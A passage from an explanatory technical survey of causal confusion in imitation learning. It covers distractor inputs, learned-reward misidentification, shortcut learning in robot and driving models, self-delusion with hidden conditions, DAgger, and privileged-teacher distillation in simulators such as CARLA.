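The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without) and would be weak evidence alone, but the results on all three driving measures are consistent. A car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. But history can also be useful, because a run of similar actions may reflect a hidden condition that the learner needs to infer.

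### Choosing the causes by experiment

Analyzing the recordings more closely may not be enough to find the true causes. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the demonstrator's action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits and the previous action carried 0.654, so correlation does not distinguish the previous action from the real causes. Causal-discovery algorithms instead measure how much information an input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs then carried almost none (0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits), so an algorithm would classify none of them as a cause. The current state follows exactly from the previous state and action, so it adds no information even though the demonstrator acts on it.

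The remedy therefore relies on intervention. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. Training a separate policy for each would be impractical, so the researchers trained a single network. At each training step, the program picks a random subset of the inputs, blanks out the rest, and tells the network which remain. The network learns to predict the action from any subset, so it contains a policy for every possible set of causes.

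The program can choose among these policies by trial runs. It picks a subset of the inputs, lets the corresponding policy act for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression over the episodes then estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and in later trials the program picks the helpful inputs more often. With *n* inputs, the regression estimates only *n* weights instead of a separate score for each of the 2ⁿ subsets.

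Alternatively, the program can run the mixture of policies, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and query the demonstrator about what to do in them. For the car, a revealing situation would be a pedestrian ahead while the brake light is off. The program then keeps the inputs whose policies best match the demonstrator's answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs and asking the demonstrator both identified the true causes. After tens of episodes, trial runs brought performance close to that of the learner without the distraction. DAgger also corrects the fault, but it needed hundreds of labels to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. In the Atari games, a second network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs then improved performance in all three games, but asking the demonstrator did not work. The researchers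 suggest that agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for reward.

Both methods assume that causes and distractions appear in separate inputs. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after questions to the demonstrator. Trial runs also let bad policies act, and some of the candidate policies for the car would never brake, so the trials belong in a simulator or on a closed track.

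Adversarial imitation instead trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the learner trains to make the two indistinguishable. In Hopper this worked equally well with and without the previous action, but took about 1,500 episodes. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) point out in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* that the discriminator can itself rely on accidental differences. They penalised it for using cues whose meaning changes from one setting to another. With one training algorithm, the penalty raised the score of a simulated four-legged robot from 2,163 to 4,291, against the demonstrator's 4,304. A simulated running robot improved from 942 to 2,353, but its demonstrator scored 9,019.

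### Masking inputs by varying the start

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for selecting inputs that requires control only over the state in which each demonstration begins. It uses no trial runs, rewards or questions to the demonstrator.

Suppose engineers start each demonstration with a pedestrian at a different, randomly chosen distance. That distance affects both the pedestrian's apparent size in the first image and how hard the driver brakes in the next moments, so the algorithm keeps the pedestrian as an input. The dashboard light doesn't depend on the distance or anything else the engineers varied, because nobody has braked yet, so the algorithm masks it. This test would be useless later in the drive, when earlier events have made nearly everything correlated with everything else.

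For each feature, the algorithm looks for a starting variable on which both the feature's first value and one of the demonstrator's first *H* actions depend. It masks the feature if there is no such variable. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, the algorithm almost surely never masks a feature that influences the demonstrator. The proof requires that

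- the causal diagram is the same at every time step, and the data show no independences beyond those it implies;
- the demonstrator reacts only to observations that derive from the underlying state, and does so within *H* steps;
- the starting states cover the whole range of possible states;
- the probability distributions are smooth in a technical sense.

The algorithm is guaranteed to keep true causes, but it may also keep some distractions. Deliberately varying the starting state never makes it miss a distraction that it would have caught with natural starts. On a finite dataset, the guarantee can fail because the algorithm ignores any dependence below a chosen threshold. It could therefore discard a warning lamp that matters in only one start out of a thousand. Covering every starting state is also difficult outside a simulator, since some of those states put a fast car a metre from a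 pedestrian.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, and on a two-jointed arm. In both tasks, a coloured mark in the corner of the image revealed the previous action. With the algorithm's mask, the learner did much better than an ordinary clone and nearly as well as a learner whose designers had covered the mark by hand. It still fell short of the hand-covered version on the arm, probably because the image encoder had not fully separated the mark from the rest of the scene.

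### Asking people what mattered

Demonstrators can also say what they were paying attention to. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands 20 cm to the cup's left. If the cup is at *c* and the bowl at *b*, the rules "go to *c*" and "go to *b* + 20" both fit every demonstration, and so does any weighted average of the two. If the bowl later moves 10 cm, a robot that relies only on the bowl misses the cup by 10 cm, and one that weights both equally misses by 5 cm. More demonstrations with the same arrangement cannot show which rule is right. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for linear policies and proposes that people supply the missing information.

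In one method, the person sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and says things like "pick up the cup" while demonstrating. Software finds the marked and mentioned objects in each image and blacks out everything else. The robot then trains on the blacked-out images, and part of its internal representation must reproduce the markers' positions. In a second stage, another network learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

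In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had stood only on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, the new method almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. In a test with ten volunteers, each person taught for five minutes with markers and speech as cues and five minutes without. They gave about nine demonstrations with the cues and eleven without. The robot then placed a cup under a coffee machine in over 77% of trials when taught with the cues, and in about 40% when taught without them. Eight of the ten volunteers had dealt with robots before, so newcomers might find the cues harder to give.

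Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget to mention an essential object. This is a serious weakness for safety because experienced people often avoid hazards without thinking about them. A cook who steers around a hot pan by habit may mention only the cup. The software would then black out the pan, and the robot would learn from images that don't show the reason for the detour.

### The same mistake in learned rewards

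Instead of demonstrating a task, people can compare pairs of recorded attempts and say which they prefer. A network then learns a reward *r* for which the probability of preferring attempt B to attempt A is

exp *r*(B) / (exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B)),

and a policy trains to maximise it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 comparisons for each. A program generated the preferences from a known reward, so the researchers could check the result against it.

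| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The problem was the learned reward, not the training of the policies. For feeding, the learned reward gave the poor policy 277 points and the good one 124. In the recorded attempts, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the learned reward rose as the spoon moved further in that direction, when it should have depended on the spoon's distance from the mouth. The best-scoring policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The recorded attempts included no example from which the reward model could learn that this was wrong, just as the driver's recordings rarely showed a pedestrian with the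 brake light off.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which is also a true cause of the reward. Reward models that predicted comparisons more accurately did not always lead to better behaviour. One set with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

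Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward model, although the preferences depended on it. Success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn what people wanted without that information.

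*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this fault reward confusion. A related failure can occur even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

### How common the fault is now

Causal confusion, which many researchers now call shortcut learning, was still widespread in robot and driving models in 2025 and 2026. There is no overall rate because tests have covered individual models, not a representative sample, but the problem appears in leading systems. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) lists it as unsolved for driving. Even a model that receives only the car's own motion and navigation instructions can get competitive scores on some driving tests.

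Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three such models to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from another part of their training data. A fourth model, π0, had learned one instruction from one camera angle and a second instruction from another. When the researchers gave it the second instruction from the first angle, it carried out the first instruction.

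Large robot datasets encourage this because they combine many small collections, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Take two equally large collections that share no viewpoints and no tasks, with viewpoint and task independent within each. Xing and colleagues show that the link between viewpoint and task across the whole dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the total variety within the collections, measured in bits. If each has a single viewpoint and a single task, *C* is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, *C* is 8 and the link falls to one third. Letting the same viewpoints appear in both collections weakens it further.

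A robot can make a similar mistake with readings of its own position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained the π0 model to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts at that height and in none of 30 at either 72 or 90 cm. It succeeded every time once the arm's height reading was shifted to match the new table, so the reading was the source of the failure. Without any position readings, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at 72 cm but only 17 at 90 cm. Wider-angle cameras on the wrist raised the result at 90 cm to 29.

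For cars, the misleading input is often speed. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, placed stationary obstacles in front of a simulated car driven by NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5. In 58.1% of samples, the planned path ran into the obstacle. The model had registered the obstacle, since a simple readout of its internal image representation could detect it almost perfectly. But the car's recent speed influenced the plan far more. On recordings of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion about twelve times as much as blanking the cameras.

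The fault also appeared when the car could keep replanning. In 24 reconstructed scenes where a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a crash, the model hit it in 13. Ordinary recordings would hardly have revealed this, because human drivers seldom let themselves get into such danger. In logged driving with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of planned paths ran into it, mainly because the objects were cars parked at the kerb and no braking was necessary. When Cercola and colleagues gave the planner the obstacle's exact position and penalised paths that ran through it, without retraining, the car avoided the stopped vehicle in all 24 scenes. The model could brake, so better cameras alone would not have solved the problem.

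Other driving models also use a speed reading without checking it against the images. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), a false speed lowered the accuracy of several vision-language models below a random baseline. Cameras still matter in some systems. In one test case in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), the model slowed down for a stationary car in the road with its cameras on but not with them off.

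Unlike the brake light, speed is something a driver has good reason to use, since a faster car needs more room to stop, so deleting it makes the driving worse. In the benchmark *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), removing the car's own motion from the inputs lowered a driving score from 86.8 to 86.2 and made the model more sensitive to blurred images. One compromise, from *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), is a network with two branches, one of which plans from the surroundings alone. For robot arms, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites a method that switches off the wrist camera only while the gripper is closed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the inputs and trains the robot to predict features of future scenes that stay the same when the visual setting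 changes. On LIBERO-Plus, which tests robots under altered visual conditions, this method succeeded 69.1% of the time, 11.4 percentage points more than the best alternative.

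## Recovering a hidden condition from history

A record of the recent past can make up for a missing sensor, although a car's recent speed misled the driving models described above. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for invisible ice on the road. A self-driving car trained on their trips doesn't get the forecast, but if its wheels slip a little at the first two bends, it has enough information to infer the ice and drive the rest of the way as the drivers would.

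The ice is a condition set by chance before the trip begins and fixed until the trip ends. The demonstrator knows it from the start, but the learner has to infer it from its own history, *h*_t = (*s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*_t), the states it has observed and the actions it has taken. Here *s* is the part of the state that both demonstrator and learner observe. Whether the inference succeeds depends largely on how the learner treats its own past actions.

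### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recorded games learns, correctly, that the box the demonstrator opens contains the prize. When the model itself has to play, it picks a box at random, say box 1. Every recorded opening of box 1 revealed a prize, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty:

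P(prize | A = 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. Here the demonstrator's past actions are informative, unlike the brake light, which added nothing to what the camera already showed. The error is to treat the learner's actions as informative in the same way.

Over many steps, self-delusion can produce latching, where the learner keeps repeating its own earlier action. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites reports going back to 2006 of driving systems that latched onto a steering, braking or acceleration command once they had access to history. The car on the icy road would start fast, because most roads are dry, and then treat its own speed as a sign that the road isn't icy.

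### One extra term

Let *c* be the hidden condition, π_D(*a* | *c*, *s*) the demonstrator's policy, and P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *c*) the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. Swamy and colleagues compare two formulas for the learner's belief about *c*. The first treats every past action as the demonstrator's:

p_off(*c* | *h*_t) ∝ p(*c*) ∏ π_D(*a*_i | *c*, *s*_i) P(*s*_{i+1} | *s*_i, *a*_i, *c*).

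The second treats them as the learner's own:

p_on(*c* | *h*_t) ∝ p(*c*) ∏ P(*s*_{i+1} | *s*_i, *a*_i, *c*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and each product runs over the steps so far. The formulas differ only in the term π_D(*a*_i | *c*, *s*_i), the probability that the demonstrator would have taken the recorded action if *c* were true. This term should be included when the demonstrator is acting but not when the learner is. The learner chooses its actions without knowing *c*, so only their consequences give new information about *c*.

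Under either formula, the learner chooses its next action by averaging the demonstrator's policy over its belief:

π(*a* | *h*_t) = Σ p(*c* | *h*_t) π_D(*a* | *c*, *s*_t),

where the sum runs over the possible conditions. With p_off, this is the best possible predictor of the demonstrator's next action, so behavioural cloning with full history converges on it as the data grow. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore cannot cure the delusion.

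Suppose one trip in ten is icy, drivers go fast in 99% of moments on dry roads and 1% on icy ones, and a wheel slip is ten times as likely on ice. The car goes fast for a moment and its wheels slip. The correct formula raises the odds of ice from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. The off-policy formula also divides the odds by 99, because it treats the car's own speed as evidence of a dry road, so the probability of ice falls from 10% to 1.1% despite the slip. The same error can make the car too cautious. If it happened to start slowly on a dry road, its slowness would count as evidence of ice, and it might drive slowly for the whole trip.

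### Five arms and a noisy signal

Swamy and colleagues tested the two formulas on a bandit problem they adapted from Ortega's team. The player repeatedly pulls one of five arms, and the same arm is correct for the whole episode. After each pull the player sees a plus or a minus, which is wrong with probability ε_obs. The demonstrator knows the correct arm but, with probability ε_exp, pulls one of the other four at random.

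Suppose ε_exp is 0.05 and ε_obs is 0.4. The learner starts with no information about which arm is correct, pulls a wrong arm and sees a minus. The table shows how this changes the odds that the pulled arm is correct rather than any given other arm.

| | Off-policy formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the pull itself | 0.95 / 0.0125 = 76 | none |
| Factor for the minus | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
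| Combined change in the odds | × 51 | × 0.67 |
| Probability that the pulled arm is correct (20% before) | 93% | 14% |

Another pull of the same arm followed by another minus would multiply the off-policy odds by 51 again. The learner grows more confident in the wrong arm with each minus it sees.

In the experiments, each learner played 2,000 rounds, and the results for each setting are averages over 100 trials. The learner with the correct formula matched the demonstrator at every value of ε_obs except 0.5, where the signal carried no information. Where the off-policy learner latched, it picked an arm at random and stayed with it, so it was right in a fifth of episodes.

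A slight change in either error rate could determine whether the learner latched. By the arithmetic above, with ε_exp at 0.05 and a signal that is wrong 1% of the time, pulling a wrong arm and seeing a minus multiplies that arm's odds by 0.77, so the learner tends to move on. If the signal is wrong 2% of the time, the factor is 1.55, and the learner tends to stay. A more careless demonstrator makes latching less likely, because each pull is then weaker evidence that the arm is correct.

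These learners calculated the formulas exactly, but trained networks behave the same way. Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which has a built-in memory, on demonstrations of a similar bandit. Its choices closely followed the off-policy formula, and it did much worse than the demonstrator when it had to pull the arms itself.

### Labels for the learner's own guesses

DAgger corrects this error. If the learner pulls arm 1 when arm 3 is correct, the demonstrator labels the situation "arm 3". Over many episodes, the labels are related to the signals that followed the learner's guesses but not to the guesses themselves, so the network learns to rely on the signals. Ortega and colleagues point out that this differs from DAgger's original purpose of limiting compounding errors. That original benefit shrinks as a clone gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but self-delusion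 remains even if the clone predicts perfectly.

Swamy and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on two simulated robots, one two-legged and one four-legged, which had to run at a speed drawn at random for each episode. The demonstrator saw the target speed. The two-legged learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, while the four-legged learner received the target after 200 steps. Some learners saw only the current state, and others also saw the previous four states and actions. On both robots, the extra history lowered the clone's reward. It caused no sharp drop in the DAgger learner's reward and eventually helped that learner predict the demonstrator's actions better.

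All the learners started with 25 demonstrations, but the DAgger learners also received labels on about 200 runs of their own, which may explain part of their advantage. Vuorio's team avoided this problem by generating unlimited demonstrations. Their three tasks were a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a runner with a hidden target speed and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. They added noise so that the demonstrator's actions would be a clearer clue to the hidden condition than the world's response. The clone still did much worse than an identical learner that was given the hidden condition, while DAgger came close to the informed learner's performance in all three tasks.

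### Identifiable and recoverable

Swamy and colleagues also proved when a learner can catch up with a better-informed demonstrator. They measure the average imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the learner's, divided by the number of steps *T*. For an on-policy method such as DAgger, the gap in the long run is at most

ε_on(∞) × *H*,

where ε_on(∞) is the error that remains in matching the demonstrator after a very long history. *H* is the most that one wrong action can cost, called *u* in the earlier DAgger bound. For cloning, the corresponding bound is the sum of the errors at every step, so early mistakes count in full however long the episode lasts.

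The learner's average reward therefore approaches the demonstrator's under two conditions. The first, identifiability, requires that a long enough history reveal whatever about the hidden condition affects the reward and the right action, and that the learner be able to represent a policy that uses this information. The second, recoverability, requires that *H* stay small compared with the episode's length.

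Whether a learner can identify the hidden condition can depend on what it tries. The proof for the bandit assumes that the learner keeps pulling every arm occasionally, by accident or on purpose. On a road, the equivalent might be braking lightly to test the grip. Demonstrators who already know about the ice have no reason to test the grip. Vuorio and colleagues note that even a learner with the correct belief formula may not discover the hidden condition as quickly as possible, because that can require deliberate exploration.

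Recoverability fails when a mistake cannot be undone, such as stepping off a cliff, because *H* then grows with *T*. Even a small remaining error can be ruinous. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a learner whose chance of stepping off a cliff at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1). That chance approaches zero over time, but the probability that the learner is still on the cliff after *T* steps is only 1/(*T* + 1), or 1% after 99 steps.

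The theorem concerns the average over unlimited time, so it holds however many early mistakes the learner makes, provided the learner survives them. A slip at 30 km/h on an icy road is useful evidence, but one at 110 km/h on a bend may cause a crash. Before the history contains any evidence, the learner has to decide how cautious to be from the prior probability of ice and the severity of a crash. If one trip in ten is icy and every fast start on ice ended in a crash, then by the earlier comparison, starting slowly would be better whenever a crash is more than nine times as bad as a needless slow start. Starting slowly also lets the car gather evidence at lower risk.

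### A condition that lasts and one that changes

This is consistent with the proofs that imitation can be impossible when a hidden variable matters. In the tail-light example, where the reward was Y = A ⊕ U, the unrecorded variable U took a new random value at each encounter, so earlier encounters didn't help predict it. Suppose U stays the same for a whole trip and the learner sees Y after each action. Its first guess has a 50% chance of being right, but seeing Y reveals U, so it can choose correctly from then on. Its average shortfall per encounter over *T* encounters is then 0.5/*T*.

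A clone would still earn nothing on half of its trips. With U fixed, the demonstrator repeats one action for the whole trip and always earns 1. The clone picks its first action at random and then repeats it, even when that action is wrong. The recordings never include Y = 0, so they contain no example of what to do after a wrong guess. DAgger would provide such examples.

Many hidden conditions fall between these extremes. As Vuorio's team acknowledge, a factor in driving may affect only a short section of road. If the ice covers only one bridge, the car may reach the far side before it has slipped enough times for the learner to infer that there is ice.

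### Without a demonstrator to ask

DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available to label new situations. Ortega and colleagues explain that with recordings alone, a demonstration cannot continue once the learner's action differs from the recorded one. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a different hidden condition. In 2021 they called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

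Vuorio and colleagues proved that this problem can be solved in principle. Their proof requires infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, a hidden condition that stays fixed within each one, and a demonstrator who keeps taking every action in every state. Each demonstration then shows how the world responds under its condition, and the learner can compare its own experience with all of them. The error-prone bandit player would eventually provide such data, but careful drivers would not, because they avoid going fast on ice.

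Their practical method replaces the missing data with exploration. The learner tries actions without knowing the condition, and one network learns to infer the condition from their effects. That network then estimates the condition in each demonstration, and a second network learns to imitate the demonstrator with this estimate as an extra input. The method matched DAgger in two of the three simulated tasks and came close in the third. In all three, it did better than GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that in theory can solve the same problem. The method doesn't need a demonstrator on call, but for an icy road, the exploration would have to happen in a simulator or on a test track.

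The method of Shao and colleagues, described earlier, needs no exploration and allows the hidden condition to change during an episode. But it still trains the learner to match the demonstrator's average action given a history that the demonstrator produced, so the learner's own past actions can mislead the learner about the hidden condition.

### Robots with longer memories

Many robot policies still act on the current image alone or on very few images. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how harmful a longer history is. Most test whether a robot can remember something it saw earlier, which is easier than inferring something only the demonstrator knew.

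A policy can misuse history by depending too little on its past actions, as well as by latching onto them. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before. Older regression policies, which output a single best estimate, were more predictable than the demonstrators, as one would expect if they were copying their own previous actions. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, were far less predictable, so their actions depended too little on what they had just done. To correct this, the paper's method trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as plan future ones. In use, the policy generates several plans and keeps the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. On average, these changes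 tripled the success rate of policies with long histories.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures to a lack of coverage, because a clumsy robot soon has a history unlike any in the demonstrations. One simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, so it had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. When the researchers trained the robot's image network to predict that number, the network counted better on unseen demonstrations but worse on the robot's own attempts, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

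One solution is to give the policy only a few key images from the past, such as the moment a drawer opened. A separate vision-language model selects them. Across four tasks with real robots, this policy succeeded 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 31.8% for a policy that reconstructed past actions, 12.8% for one given the full history and 14.4% for one given only the current image. However, the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to respond, which would be too slow for many hazards.

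In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found plain long histories less fragile. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the centre of a table, move away and then push the block back to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations, a long history made the robot less successful, but with 48 or more it helped. Robots that managed the pushing usually chose the correct side, so the main difficulty was handling the block rather than remembering where it had been. The choice of network also mattered greatly, and one common design often failed with long histories. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

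Some robots also learn from failed attempts, in tasks where a wrong guess does little harm. In *MemBodied* (2026), a robot had to find out by trial which way round two batteries went. A meter showed the result briefly and then returned to rest. When the robot managed to insert both batteries, it completed the task in 20 of 23 runs with memory and 8 of 20 without. Without memory, it made a median of four more attempts after a failed test.

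In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to open refrigerators when it was unclear which way the door would swing. The demonstrators didn't know either, so the recordings included wrong pulls followed by corrections, which a better-informed demonstrator would never have produced. A policy with memory learned from these recordings to try the other direction after a failure, while one without memory tended to repeat its mistake.

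## Teachers trained with information the learner will not have

The people who pulled refrigerator doors the wrong way were useful demonstrators because they had no more information than the robot. In simulation, engineers usually give the teacher more information than the student. They build a teacher that reads the exact state of the simulated world, including whatever is behind the walls, and then train a student to copy it from camera images.

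### The two-stage recipe

In the first stage, the teacher learns by reinforcement learning or follows hand-written rules. Its input is a short list of exact quantities, such as the position and speed of every car. A policy that learned from raw images by trial and error would need far more practice, because it would have to learn what the images show as well as what to do. In the second stage, the simulator renders what the student's sensors would register, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from that input. The student can use behavioural cloning or DAgger, because the teacher is a program that can label every situation the student encounters. Researchers often call this method "learning by cheating", after the title of a 2019 paper on driving.

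The recipe can work very well. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach one it has to pick up. The arm often blocks its own camera. The teacher always has every object's position, while the student gets one clear view at the start, a simulated forecast of the teacher's moves, a memory, and whatever the camera shows along the way. In 511 simulated scenes, the student succeeded 90.7% of the time and the teacher 96.7%. With 26,373 training labels in each case, the student succeeded 87.8% of the time when some of the labels were for situations it had reached in its own attempts, and 66.7% when all came from the teacher's attempts. On a real arm, the student took about a third as long as the teacher, which had to withdraw the arm repeatedly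 to get a full view.

Unlike many students, this one had seen the whole scene once, so it lacked information only about what had changed out of its sight since then.

### Two states that look the same

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, trace the problem to pairs of states that the teacher can tell apart and the student cannot. With T for the teacher and S for the student, let

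*f*_S(*s*₁) = *f*_S(*s*₂) = *o*, but π_T(· | *f*_T(*s*₁)) ≠ π_T(· | *f*_T(*s*₂)).

Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the teacher's action probabilities in the two states, and let *s*₁ account for a share *w* of the occasions when the student observes *o*. The student must respond to *o* with a single set of probabilities, *q*. Cloning minimises the average divergence

*w* KL(*p*₁ ‖ *q*) + (1 − *w*) KL(*p*₂ ‖ *q*),

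where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly *q* predicts the teacher's actions and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is *q* = *w p*₁ + (1 − *w*) *p*₂, the average of the teacher's two behaviours. But *q* cannot equal both *p*₁ and *p*₂, so if both states occur, some divergence always remains. More data or a larger network would not remove it. If the teacher always goes left in *s*₁ and right in *s*₂, and the two are equally common, the student goes each way half the time and the remaining divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

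Weihs, Jain and colleagues prove the averaging rule for any number of states in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020). The remainder disappears if, given the student's observation, the teacher's action does not depend on the teacher's own observation, because the student then has everything it needs to copy the teacher.

How much reward the student loses is a separate question. A standard bound on the loss is

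2√2 *R*_max √ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the average divergence, *R*_max the largest reward available in one step, and γ the factor by which each further step into the future counts for less. With γ = 0.99, this keeps the loss below a tenth of the largest possible total reward only if ε is under about 0.00000013. A divergence of 0.69 therefore leaves no useful guarantee. The student may still do well if the hidden difference doesn't matter to the outcome, which is what the π-backdoor test checks.

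A teacher that always knows where the danger is has no use for a safe fallback and never demonstrates one, and a student that copies it can do much worse as a result. Weihs and colleagues devised a game with four doors that shows this. The first door has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. One of the remaining three hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which is which and always earns 2. A student that copies it opens one of those three at random and loses 0.67 on average. The combination never changes, so a student that learned it could earn 1 every time, but the teacher never uses the first door, so its demonstrations don't contain the combination.

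### Hidden road users and thin margins

In the driving simulator CARLA, better teachers at first produced better students, so researchers made the teachers as strong as they could. By 2025, the students' performance had levelled off well below their teachers'. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues therefore adapted the teacher to the student in *LEAD* (2025). They began with PDM-Lite, a rule-based teacher that plans from the exact position and motion of every road user. The student, TransFuser v5, drives using cameras and a laser scanner (lidar).

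Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two mismatches in what teacher and student observe. In visibility asymmetry, the teacher reacts to things outside the student's sensor coverage. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student's recording shows a car braking on an empty street. The derivation above applies directly, because the same images appear elsewhere without braking.

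Uncertainty asymmetry can arise even when the teacher and student observe the same car. The teacher has its exact speed and acceleration, while the student has only an estimate. Suppose a car needs 3.5 seconds to turn across oncoming traffic, and the teacher turns whenever it will have at least half a second to spare. An oncoming car 60 metres away at 15 metres per second will arrive in 4 seconds, so the teacher goes. If the student's speed estimates can be wrong by 3 metres per second, a car it estimates at 15 may be doing 18. That car would arrive in 3.3 seconds and hit the student during the turn. The teacher would have waited for the faster car, but the student can't tell the two apart. To keep the half-second margin at 18 metres per second, the student would need a gap of 72 metres. The margin in the teacher's turns at 60 metres is therefore safe only with exact measurements.

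To reduce visibility asymmetry, Nguyen and colleagues made the teacher

- ignore moving road users outside the student's camera view, with allowance for their size, the weather and the time of day;
- respond only to traffic lights that the camera can see;
- drive no faster than the surrounding traffic or the posted limit, whichever is lower, since the student sees speed signs only now and then.

To reduce uncertainty asymmetry, they made it

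- brake for visible hazards nearby, even if the exact calculation predicts no collision;
- slow down at night and in heavy rain;
- treat oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when turning across their path.

Changes to the teacher that account for visibility mostly remove caution that the student could not have timed correctly, while those that account for uncertainty add caution that the teacher didn't need for itself. Filtering the teacher's inputs makes it ignore hidden pedestrians, but does not by itself make it allow for them, as a careful driver does by slowing beside a parked van in case somebody steps out.

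The team then recorded the same amount of driving as in the original dataset, on the same roads, and trained the same student model on it. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

| | Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original teacher | 22.51 | 83.56 |
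| Student of the modified teacher | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Original teacher | 73 | 97.0 |
| Modified teacher | 73 | 96.8 |

The student scores are averages over three training runs. The 11.5-point gain on the long routes is much larger than the variation between runs (±4.42 with the original teacher and ±1.50 with the modified one). The gain on the short routes is small, perhaps because mistakes have less time to accumulate.

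The teacher's own score hardly changed, but it completed 93% of the long routes on average, down from 100%, and drove 96.6% of the short ones without an infraction, up from 92.3%. The experiment introduced all six changes together, so its results don't show which kind of asymmetry did more harm. The changes also required hand-tuning for driving, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether similar changes would help with learned teachers or human demonstrators.

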